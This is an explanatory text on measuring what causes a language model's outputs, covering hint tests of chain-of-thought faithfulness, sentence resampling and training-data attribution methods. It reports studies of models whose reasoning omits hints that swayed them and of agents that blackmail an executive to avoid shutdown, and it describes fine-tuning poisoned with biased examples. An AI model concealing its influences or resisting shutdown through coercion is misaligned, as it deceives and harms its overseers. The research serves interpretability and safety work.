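Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure both paths for a hint added to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Writing a for the hinted answer,

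direct effect = P(a | question with hint, reasoning written without it) − P(a | question alone, same reasoning)

indirect effect = P(a | question alone, reasoning written with the hint) − P(a | question alone, reasoning written without it).

They averaged these over the questions in three datasets, for three models of three to eight billion parameters. They used only reasoning that a language model judged never to mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset. Which effect was larger depended on the case. A hint that gave the answer in a metadata tag acted mostly directly, while one that marked the answer with black squares acted mostly through the reasoning. The judge was unreliable, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, so some of the reasoning they used may have mentioned the hint.

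The direct effect takes less work to measure because two scoring passes are enough when the reasoning is fixed. Measuring the total effect requires new reasoning in every run, so the variance returns and each condition again needs 90 draws. An investigator who can see the model's probabilities needs fewer draws, because they can sample only the reasoning and then read the probability of approval. In this example, that lowers the summed variance from 0.46 to 0.16, so 31 draws per condition are enough. This doesn't help if the reasoning already states the decision, because the probability is then close to 0 or 1.

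### The self-attribution fallacy

Methods that divide credit among all the tokens the model has read have a related problem. Under the Attribution Contract, the model's own earlier tokens can be eligible for credit. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude that the prompt did not matter because those tokens received a lot of credit.

In Nguyen's test on a mixture-of-experts model, an average of 29 percent of the attribution went to tokens the model had already generated, 25 percent to the question, and 10 percent to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The remaining 36 percent went to formatting tokens, much of it to a marker with no content at the start of the text. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so these shares may be very different for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens.

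The 29 percent is correct as a measure of which tokens helped predict the next one. But the model wrote the earlier output tokens in response to the prompt, so their share includes influence that began with the prompt. Nguyen describes someone who finds an invented fact in a summary, sees that most of the credit goes to the preceding words of the summary, and concludes that the source document played no part. They might then try to fix the model's decoding when the problem is a misleading passage in the document.

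One remedy is to hold the generated text fixed and give credit only to the prompt. In Nguyen's test, this changed about half of the top five prompt tokens. But it still measures only the direct effect on one token, which is 5 percentage points in the refund example. Scoring the reasoning together with the answer also measures the effect that passes through the reasoning. If we treat the favourable reasoning as a single text, deleting S lowers its log probability by ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.69 and that of the approval after it by ln(0.80/0.75) = 0.06. But like any score of an exact text, this one also counts changes in wording.

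### Resampling from one sentence onward

An investigator may also want to know which step of the reasoning mattered. Older tests stop the model partway through and force it to answer at once. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let it finish instead. For each sentence of a recorded trace, their method has four steps:

1. Keep the text before the sentence, and let the model write a new sentence and everything after it, 100 times.
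2. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and let the model continue from there, also 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the continuations (called rollouts) whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

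The third step matters because a model often writes the same thing again. Suppose a sentence in the assistant's reasoning raises the chance of approval from 0.3 to 0.5, but the model replaces it with an equivalent sentence 80 percent of the time. Without the filter, the approval rate in the first set is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46, which is only 4 points below 0.5, even though the sentence's effect is 20 points. With the filter, the measured effect is 20 points, but only about 20 of the 100 rollouts remain to measure it.

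Bogdan and colleagues counted two sentences as different in meaning if the similarity between their embeddings was below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data. They applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at temperature 0.6. From 1,000 maths problems they chose ten that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

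Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had larger effects than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. Forcing the model to answer immediately made the calculations seem most important instead. A calculation may be necessary for the answer and still have little effect in the resampling test, because once the model has chosen a plan, it will do the calculation in nearly every rollout.

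One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each give 20, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The model starts with 20, and the share of rollouts that end in the correct answer falls steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. The share rises sharply at the thirteenth sentence, where the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the rise, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

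Bogdan and colleagues studied only 20 traces, and they chose problems with mixed results, where a single sentence can affect the answer most. Their general ranking of sentence types may not hold for easier questions or for decisions such as refunds.

### When a removed idea comes back

Replacing a sentence doesn't keep its content out of the rest of the trace. The assistant may drop the remark that the item arrived broken, then make the same point three sentences later. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore resample again from wherever the idea reappears. They define the sentence's resilience as the number of times they have to do this before the idea stops reappearing. They calculate the sentence's effect using only rollouts in which the idea never returns.

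Macar and colleagues tried this on a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on misbehaving agents. A model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling and had a measured effect close to zero on the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

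However, selecting rollouts by what they contain later can make a sentence appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the refund assistant writes "so the customer should get a refund" in every trace that ends in approval and in no others. Rollouts without the sentence will never end in approval, even if the sentence only restates a decision already made. Part of the large effect of planning sentences may arise this way, because a trace with no plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail. The low result for self-preservation is harder to explain by selection. Macar and colleagues still present it as suggestive, since a goal could influence the model's internal calculations without appearing in the text.

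The emails were the same in every rollout, so the experiment tests steps in the reasoning and cannot show whether the threat of a shutdown caused the blackmail. Testing that would require running the agent many times with and without the emails that mention the shutdown.

### Why one edited trace can mislead

A quicker test is to rewrite one sentence of the reasoning by hand and see whether the answer changes. The continuation is a single random draw, so this test has all the problems of the one-draw test. The edit may also be something the model would never have written at that point. Macar and colleagues compared sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts from several sources. Sentences they wrote themselves, or copied from other models or from the same model in another context, mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model produced at that point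 had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. Immediately after the insertion, the model continued as if the sentence weren't there 25 percent of the time with handwritten sentences and 11 percent of the time with its own.

An unnatural edit can still have a large effect if it is strong enough. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted text into a model's reasoning to make it omit a particular item from a list. With 100 generations per condition, the strongest insertions lowered the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that included the item by a median of 88 percentage points, and milder ones by 60.

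When editing an intermediate step doesn't change the answer, the model may have worked out the answer from the prompt without using that step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) finds that models often write intermediate steps that agree with their answers but don't reliably revise the answer when someone edits those steps. Edits were also better at disturbing an existing answer than at correcting a wrong one, so a test that makes only one kind of edit can give a lopsided result.

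For the refund assistant, the best approach is therefore to have the model write many alternatives at the chosen point and let each run to the end. A handwritten edit tests how the assistant responds to that particular text, but if the edit has no effect, that gives little evidence about the effect of the sentence it replaced.

### Hint tests

Investigators often use hints to test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, find the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic made the test well known with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

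When an answer moves to the hinted option by chance, there is no influence to acknowledge. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 40 percent of the time with the hint and 10 percent without it. In 100 runs with the hint, about 40 end in the hinted answer, and at most 10 of these would have done so anyway, so at least 30 of the 40 depended on the hint. That 75 percent is the lower bound on the probability of necessity, so it holds however the sampler works. If 25 of the 40 traces don't mention the hint, at least 15 of them left it out even though the answer depended on it.

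These figures are calculated as if the observed rates were exact. With 100 runs per condition, the 95 percent interval for the 75 percent bound is about 53 to 87 percent. The bound also falls quickly as the hint loses its effect, and with rates of 12 and 10 percent it is only 17 percent. Hints may often have this little effect on newer models. Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 4 used hints in the prompt much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all.

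Macar and colleagues ran each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without it, then kept 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. This is far better than one run of each, but a question could pass with rates of 31 and 20 percent, where the bound is only 35 percent. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence, added each partial trace to the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as they kept more of the trace, which they take as evidence that the hint influences the reasoning slightly at many points. But a trace that reached the same answer by chance would probably also make that answer more likely, so the natural control is to repeat the procedure with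 traces written without the hint.

### Correcting for chance matches

Chen and colleagues' correction uses the moves to other wrong options as a measure of chance. If random changes are spread evenly over the n − 2 options that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one, then

share of moves due to the hint = 1 − (rate of moves to other options / (n − 2)) / rate of moves to the hinted option.

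Suppose a question has four options, and adding a hint moves 24 percent of answers to the hinted option and 8 percent to one of the other two, or about 4 percent each. Chance then accounts for about 4 of the 24 points, and the hint for the other 20, which is 83 percent of the moves to the hinted option. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 25 percent of those moves, and never in the ones due to chance, the corrected acknowledgment rate is 0.25/0.83, or 30 percent.

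The correction can fail because it assumes that random answer changes are spread evenly across the other options. If the model was already likely to give either its original answer or the hinted one, most random changes will go to the hinted option and the correction will be too small. Repeating the question without the hint directly measures how often the model picks the hinted option by chance, but it takes more runs.

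*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs, all at temperature zero. The study counted every move to the hinted option as influence, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The study didn't correct for chance. A correction is still needed at temperature zero because adding a hint can reverse a near-tie, just as a deletion can.

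Young's data suggest how much chance switches could matter. The weakest hint only moved a wrong answer to the top of the list, and answers switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3 percent. If that is roughly the chance rate, chance accounts for a small part of the 3,232 switches that followed a hint about stolen answers, but more than a quarter of the 650 that followed a claim about the model's earlier answer. Removing 186 unacknowledged switches from each group would raise the acknowledgement rates from 79 to 84 percent for the stolen answers and from 36 to 50 percent for the earlier answer. Chance may therefore explain part of the difference between the two hints. It can't explain why Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8 percent, is so much higher than the 39 percent in the Anthropic study, because correcting for chance would raise Young's rate further. Young suggests that more explicit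 hints, a changed model or a more generous judge may be responsible.

The choice of questions can also reduce chance matches. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and its hints point to a wrong answer. Without a list of options, a model is much less likely to give that particular wrong answer by accident. With this design, the results apply only to hints that contradict what the model would otherwise say.

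Whether the reasoning mentions the hint also varies from run to run. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples with the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90 percent at k = 16. They take this as a sign that many traces omit the hint because their reporting is incomplete. But if the mention rate were the same for every question, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 percent of its traces would reach the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who has only the single trace behind a customer's refusal needs to know the rate per trace, which in this example is 13 percent.

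## Attributing an output to training data when training is random too

An investigator can delete a sentence from a prompt to test its effect and query the same model again. To remove a training example, the investigator has to train another model, so the comparison also includes variation between training seeds.

Suppose the shop trained its assistant on 10,000 past refund cases. In one of them, which we'll call E, an employee refused a customer who had missed the returns deadline by a day. A new customer now makes a similar request, which the assistant has a 0.3 probability of refusing. It refuses, and the new customer wants to know whether E is responsible.

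The usual starting point is leave-one-out influence:

influence of E = m(model trained on everything) − m(model trained on everything except E)

Here m is any measurement of a model, such as the probability that it refuses this request. Computing the influence of every case would require training 10,000 extra models, so most methods estimate it.

### Giving an example less weight

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to lower L(θ), the average loss over N examples. The loss on a text is usually its negative log probability. Instead of removing E outright, we can reduce its contribution by ε, so that training minimises L(θ) − εℓ(θ), where ℓ is the loss on E. E counts fully at ε = 0 and not at all at ε = 1/N. At the lowest point, the slope is zero:

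∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓ(θ) = 0

The lowest point moves as ε grows. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 shows that it moves at the rate H⁻¹∇ℓ, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how L curves. Going all the way to ε = 1/N therefore changes the measurement by about

(1/N) ∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓ.

This is the influence function's estimate of the effect of removing E. The influence of E, as defined above, is the negative of this estimate.

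For example, suppose a model's single weight estimates the average of 100 numbers. The average is 5, and one of the numbers is 9. If the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and each number, H is 1 and the slope for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the estimate by 4/100 = 0.04. The actual fall is 4/99, or about 0.0404.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it. A language model's loss has many low points, and different seeds lead to different ones. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

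Some of the mismatch may come from training noise. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) describes training small image classifiers repeatedly with and without each training image, then testing whether the image affected the loss on each test image. With random starting weights, the average p-value was 0.33 for handwritten digits and 0.69 for colour photographs. An exact test would average 0.5 if no image had any effect, so 0.69 suggests their test overstates the noise. Still, the training sets had only 150 and 500 images, and a single example should matter even less among millions. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attributions only where the effect is large compared with the noise, and they found such cases to be rare.

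### This assistant, or assistants trained the same way

The customer wants to know what the assistant that refused the request would have done if it had been trained without E and every random choice in its training had been the same. The shop, which plans to train a new assistant next month, may instead want to know how assistants trained without E differ on average from those trained with it.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why a method built for the shop's question can't fully answer the customer's. If a method predicts the measurement for a newly trained model, its error has two parts:

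average squared error = (prediction − average over seeds)² + variance over seeds

A better method can reduce the first part, but the second comes from the seeds, not the data. Suppose assistants trained on the same 10,000 cases have probabilities of refusing this request that average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Even a perfect prediction of the average will typically differ from a single assistant's probability by about 4 percentage points, which could be far more than the effect of E.

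Fixing the seeds removes the second part. It is the training equivalent of sharing random draws between a factual and a counterfactual run.

### Differentiating through a training run

MAGIC gives each training example a weight wᵢ, which is 1 normally and 0 if the example is absent. With the starting weights, the data order and everything else fixed, the final measurement is an ordinary function f(w) of these weights. MAGIC approximates it with a straight line:

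f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

The predicted effect of removing E is therefore −∂f/∂w for E's weight. Setting the weight to zero keeps every other example in its place. If the shop instead deleted E from the file and reshuffled with the same seed, the other 9,999 cases could change order, and the comparison would no longer isolate E's effect.

The derivative has to account for everything that happened after the model was trained on E. The calculation starts at the end of training, with the slope of the measurement with respect to the final weights. It then moves back one training step, computes each example's contribution in that step, and finds the slope with respect to the weights before the step. It repeats this until it reaches the beginning of training. If training used an example three times, the calculation adds its three contributions.

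Going backwards through training requires the model's state at every step, which is too much to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. This works only if training is deterministic. If the algorithm splits each stretch of training into k parts, a run of T steps requires storing roughly k logₖ(T) states and takes 1 + logₖ(T) times the computation of ordinary training. For 1,024 steps, k = 32 means storing about 64 states and doing three times the computation, while k = 2 means storing about 20 states and doing eleven times the computation.

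To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with the same randomness, and computed the LDS, here the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. With 1 percent of the data removed, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. They became less accurate as more data was removed, as expected from a straight-line approximation.

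Attributing one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The customer doesn't need that much if E is the only example in question and the shop can reproduce the original run exactly, because the shop can set E's weight to zero and retrain once. MAGIC is worth the extra computation when nobody knows which example to suspect, because one calculation scores all 10,000 examples.

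The main obstacle is that ordinary training often responds erratically to small changes in an example's weight. Doubling a change may not roughly double its effect, as it would in smooth training, and may even reverse it, so the derivative is a poor predictor of what removing the example would do. Engstrom and colleagues found that the derivatives for standard training procedures were often infinite, so they modify the procedure to make it smoother. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

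This is a serious limitation for the customer. If the shop trained its assistant in the ordinary way, attributing the output of a smoother version explains a different model. Retraining the original with the same seeds answers the question about this assistant, but the answer may depend partly on those seeds, since E could be decisive with one seed and irrelevant with another.

Averaging MAGIC's predictions over several seeds answers the shop's question. Ten seeds would take as much computation as 30 to 50 training runs, but would cover every example. However, an average over seeds doesn't show what happened with any one of them.

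### Attributing many outputs at once

MAGIC needs a separate replay for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents SPELL, a method that needs fewer replays. Because differentiation is linear, one replay can compute the influence of every training example on a weighted sum of outputs. SPELL chooses a small number of these sums and uses them to estimate the influence on each output.

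They tested it on 500 outputs at a time, using an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. The table gives the LDS with 1 percent of the training data removed.

| Replays for 500 outputs | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50, with SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100, with SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500, with MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than the other practical methods with the same amount of compute, but a tenth of the replays gave only about two fifths of the full score. That may be enough for a survey of many outputs, but an investigator who has to explain a single refusal should run the full replay.

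Chen and colleagues also show that a method can fit the influences well overall and still attribute individual outputs poorly. Another of their methods, MAGE, is designed to reproduce the whole table of influences as closely as possible. With 100 replays, its relative error for the image classifier was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34, below SPELL's. A few outputs with very large influences dominate the relative error, whereas LDS counts every output equally.

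### How the spread of retrained models changes

The shop's question was about an average, but an average can leave out something the shop cares about. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution, and ask how removing an example changes the distribution of a measurement. If X is the measurement for a model trained with the example and Y for one trained without it, they suggest three ways to quantify the change:

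- mean influence, E(X) − E(Y)
- variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X)
- Wasserstein influence, the smallest root-mean-square distance by which the values of X must move to match the distribution of Y.

Suppose five assistants trained with a certain case refuse a request with probabilities 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, and five trained without it refuse with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.30, so the mean influence is zero. But removing the case raises the standard deviation from 0.014 to 0.14, and the Wasserstein influence is 0.13. Without the case, an assistant's strictness depends heavily on randomness in training.

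Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an example like this in a small regression problem. Removing data point x₃₀ shifted the average prediction more than removing any other. Removing its neighbour x₃₁ shifted the average only modestly, but made the retrained models' predictions differ much more from one another. They also found images of handwritten digits whose removal was predicted to change the variance a great deal and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

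Whether the spread matters depends on how people will use the model. If the shop trains one new assistant and a customer asks it once, the chance of a refusal is the average of the refusal probabilities over possible training runs, so that customer needs to know only the mean influence. But every customer will use the same assistant, and the shop can't average over assistants it never trained, so it might keep a case that makes the result of training more predictable.

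### Influence functions without a single lowest point

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give a better reason to use influence functions on neural networks. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the sensitivity of the weights to one example through training. For a model with one weight that uses all N examples at every step,

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηH) rₜ + ηg/N

where r is the estimated change in the weight if the example were missing, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), H is the curvature and g is the slope of the example's loss. The first term reduces the effect of earlier steps, and the second adds the effect of the latest one.

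In the earlier example of 100 numbers, H = 1 and g = −4. With η = 0.1, r starts at 0, goes to −0.004, then −0.0076, and eventually settles at g/(NH) = −0.04, which is the influence function's estimate. The same happens in a neural network if training settles near a low point, even if each seed leads to a different one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this under several conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. The result can also include a component in directions where the loss is flat, which influence functions leave out.

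This suggests that the shop could answer its question without retraining on reduced data. It would train several models on all the data, compute the influence function for each, and shift each model's measurement by the predicted amount. The shifted values approximate the results of training without E. A second proof reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-loss weights are the most likely.

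In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 90 percent late in training. The theory gives less support for using influence functions on large language models, because their developers often stop training well before the loss settles.

The distributional view also changes how to interpret failed tests. Researchers have criticised influence functions for failing to predict the result of retraining without one example (leave-one-out). Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example shifts the distribution so little that comparing a single pair of models mostly measures the difference between seeds. An influence function can therefore predict the shift correctly and still fail the test. But the same noise also prevents the test from showing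 that the method is right.

### Influence as a difference one can detect

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) define influence by how easily one can tell models trained with an example from models trained without it. To illustrate the problem, they compare two suspect examples that have the same average effect. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing the second raises it by 1 percent, but only one time in ten.

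How the two examples should be ranked depends on how many models someone can train. If they will retrain only once, removing the first is the better choice, because removing the second will probably achieve nothing. Removing the second is better if they can train 20 models and keep the best, since the chance of getting the larger gain at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

Panda and colleagues therefore start with a hypothesis test. Given one trained model, a tester must decide whether its training data included the example. The tester can make two kinds of error, a false alarm with probability α and a miss with probability β, and lowering one raises the other. The curve showing the lowest achievable β for each α fully describes the example's influence, but comparing thousands of curves is impractical.

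They argue that for training, which consists of many similar small steps, the curve approaches the one for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The influence is then a single number:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the tester can keep false alarms to 5 percent and misses to 20 percent, μ = 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.49. If μ is only 0.5, a test with 5 percent false alarms detects the example's absence 13 percent of the time.

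Estimating μ directly from its definition would require retraining the model hundreds of times. The f-INE algorithm instead uses one main training run and one auxiliary run. At regular points in the main run, it measures how closely the training gradient (the direction in which a batch of data pushes the weights) matches the gradient for the test question. It does this for batches with and without the suspect example, then computes μ from how distinguishable the two sets of measurements are. It subtracts the auxiliary run's measurements to remove trends that both runs share.

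This shortcut departs from the definition because it uses only models trained on the full dataset, never one trained without the example. The theory also gives only an upper limit on the total influence, based on the influence at one step. Because the algorithm reports the largest μ it finds over many thresholds, even an irrelevant example will usually get a nonzero score, so an investigator should compare the score with those of examples known to be irrelevant.

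f-INE's scores are much more consistent between runs than those of influence functions and two other methods, measured by how much the sets of selected examples overlap across seeds. When Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two training images, several older methods gave one of the images a very different score. But consistent scores can still be wrong. When 20 percent of the training images had the wrong label, f-INE was only 0.05 percent better at finding the mislabelled ones than TracIn, one of the methods with inconsistent scores.

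In the most relevant test for language models, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the LIMA dataset after adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden, and did the same for abortion. On ten two-choice questions per topic, the fine-tuned model gave 40 percent more negative responses about Biden and 60 percent more about abortion. The researchers ranked the training examples by their influence on the answers, with f-INE and with LESS, which averages gradient similarities over training. Averaged over three training runs, the top 20 percent of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60 percent of the poisoned Biden examples, compared with 44 percent for LESS and an expected 20 percent for random selection. Across the whole dataset, f-INE's scores varied 64 percent less between runs than LESS's, relative to their size.

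One of the poisoned examples that f-INE detected was a story about Biden's childhood that turns cynical near the end. On average, its gradient was hardly more similar to the test questions than other gradients were, but the average hides a few points in training when it was very similar.

The result is useful for cleaning a dataset but too weak to blame a particular example. LIMA has about 1,000 examples, so the top fifth contains roughly 200, of which only about 30 would be poisoned Biden examples. The ranking also shows only that f-INE can find planted examples. Testing whether removing them would undo the bias requires retraining the model without them.

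### From one completion to how often a behaviour occurs

The points above apply to any measurement of a trained model, but the choice of measurement matters when the model samples its answers. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces a generated text to training examples using the text's log probability. *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any "behavior of interest" that is a differentiable function of the model's weights, such as the total loss on a set of test examples. The Llama test used the probability of the answer to a two-choice question. These measurements all differ from how often a model refuses when it samples its answers freely.

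The two kinds of influence can even have opposite signs. Suppose the assistant refuses with "We must decline" 20 percent of the time and "No refund is due" 10 percent of the time. Without E, the rates would be 22 and 4 percent. If the recorded answer was "We must decline", removing E makes it slightly more likely, so a method that scores the recorded text will count E as working against the refusal. But removing E lowers the total refusal rate from 30 to 26 percent, so E made refusals more common.

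A simple identity connects the log probabilities of single texts to the rate of a behaviour. Let o(y) be 1 if the text y is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate is the sum of p(y) × o(y) over all texts. A small change in the model changes p(y) by p(y) times the change in log p(y), so

change in refusal rate = Σ p(y) × o(y) × change in log p(y).

The right-hand side is the outcome times the change in log probability, averaged over completions sampled from the model. Reinforcement learning uses the same identity to calculate how to make rewarded outputs more common.

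To check it, suppose the refusal rate is 0.3 and giving E more weight raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.1. The log probability of a refusal then rises by about 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the log probability of any other decision falls by about 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Three completions in ten are refusals, so the average is 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021. Calculated directly, the log-odds rise from −0.847 to −0.747, and the refusal rate rises from 0.300 to 0.321.

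The identity also helps when the outcome is a count of refusals, which an investigator can't differentiate directly because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. The investigator can instead sample completions, multiply the gradient of each one's log probability by its outcome, and average the results. This average is the gradient ∇m used in the influence function. MAGIC can also start from it, so one replay is enough for the whole behaviour, however many completions were averaged.

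The number of completions still matters, because E also affects the wording. These wording effects average to zero among refusals and among other answers, but they add noise. Subtracting the refusal rate from each outcome reduces the noise without changing the expected result, because the average change in log probability over all texts is zero. With this subtraction, about 13 completions would be enough to estimate the effect of 0.021 with a standard error of 0.005 if each text consisted only of the decision whether to refuse. If wording adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the log probability, the number rises to about 350. An investigator who can read the probability of a refusal from a single token avoids this noise.

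When the change is too large for the approximation, one can replace the change in log probability with p′(y)/p(y) − 1, where p′ is the probability under the changed model. This gives the exact change on average, but it requires having the changed model, and it fails if that model can produce texts that the original cannot.

### When the model's outputs become training data

Suppose the shop then improves its assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a request, a grader scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The assistant's sampled answers are now its training data, so removing one training event can change all the data that come after it.

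*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines the influence of such an event in two ways. Replay keeps the later data fixed and measures how the final model would change. Recollection lets the changed model generate new data. The two definitions give the same result for an ordinary dataset.

Suppose an early training event F raises the assistant's refusal rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The assistant then receives one more request. If it refuses, the grader penalises it and the refusal rate falls to a tenth of its value. Otherwise the rate stays the same.

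| Next answer | Final refusal rate with F | Final refusal rate without F |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With F, the assistant refuses the next request 80 percent of the time, so the average final refusal rate is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.224. Replay removes F but keeps the next answer the same, which gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14, so it attributes an increase of 8.4 percentage points to F. But without F, the assistant would have refused the next request only half the time and would have been penalized less often. Recollection accounts for this and gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.275. F therefore lowered the final refusal rate by 5.1 points, because it made the assistant refuse more often and the grader penalized those refusals.

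Rege proves that this kind of reversal can happen in a learning problem with only two rounds. He also shows that the effect under recollection equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the change in the later data. The correction has the same form as the identity for refusals, with whole sequences of later data in place of completions.

Better replay experiments can't supply this correction. Rege proves that two systems can match in their replay results for every possible sequence of later data, and in how often they produce each sequence, yet react differently when the model changes. Replay shows what the model learns from given data, but not which data a different model would have received.

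The correction can be made by reweighting the recorded runs if the model affects later data only through its answers and the investigator knows the probabilities of those answers. This holds if the shop's requests come from a fixed list and the grader never changes. In the example, refusals get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and other answers get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.50 = 0.275, the same as collecting the data again would give. In a long training run, each weight is a product of many such ratios, so a few runs may dominate the estimate.

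Replay is a good approximation when learning is slow. Rege shows that its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as no answer becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. An intermediate approximation lets the later data respond to the change for a limited number of rounds and then keeps the rest of the data-generating process as it was. Rege interprets several recent attribution methods for reinforcement learning, which use only recent training data, as approximations of this kind.

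If customers change what they ask for as the assistant becomes stricter, the records of a single training process are no longer enough. The shop would need to know what customers would ask a different assistant, and it can't learn that from the requests they sent to this one.

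## Checking training-data claims by retraining

Training-data attribution methods predict how a model would behave if it were trained on different data, so the direct way to check them is to retrain the model and measure what it does. The investigator trains models on many random subsets of the training set, each usually half its size, and computes the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the measured results.

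Models trained on the same subset still differ from seed to seed, so researchers usually train several per subset and average their results. For example, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses 500 models for every small-image benchmark, with five seeds for each of 100 subsets.

### How training noise lowers the score

Suppose the shop trains assistants on random halves of its 10,000 cases and measures how likely each assistant is to refuse the new customer's request. Each result is the average over seeds for that half of the data, plus noise from the particular seed. Even a perfect method can predict only the average. The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the results, but it does spread the results out. This lowers the correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations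 of the predictions and the results.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the size of the effect:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset. The noise-to-signal ratio λ is the variance between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance between the subsets' true averages. They estimated λ for an image classifier on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), GPT-2 small on WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles), and BERT on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). Each λ value is a median over test examples, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

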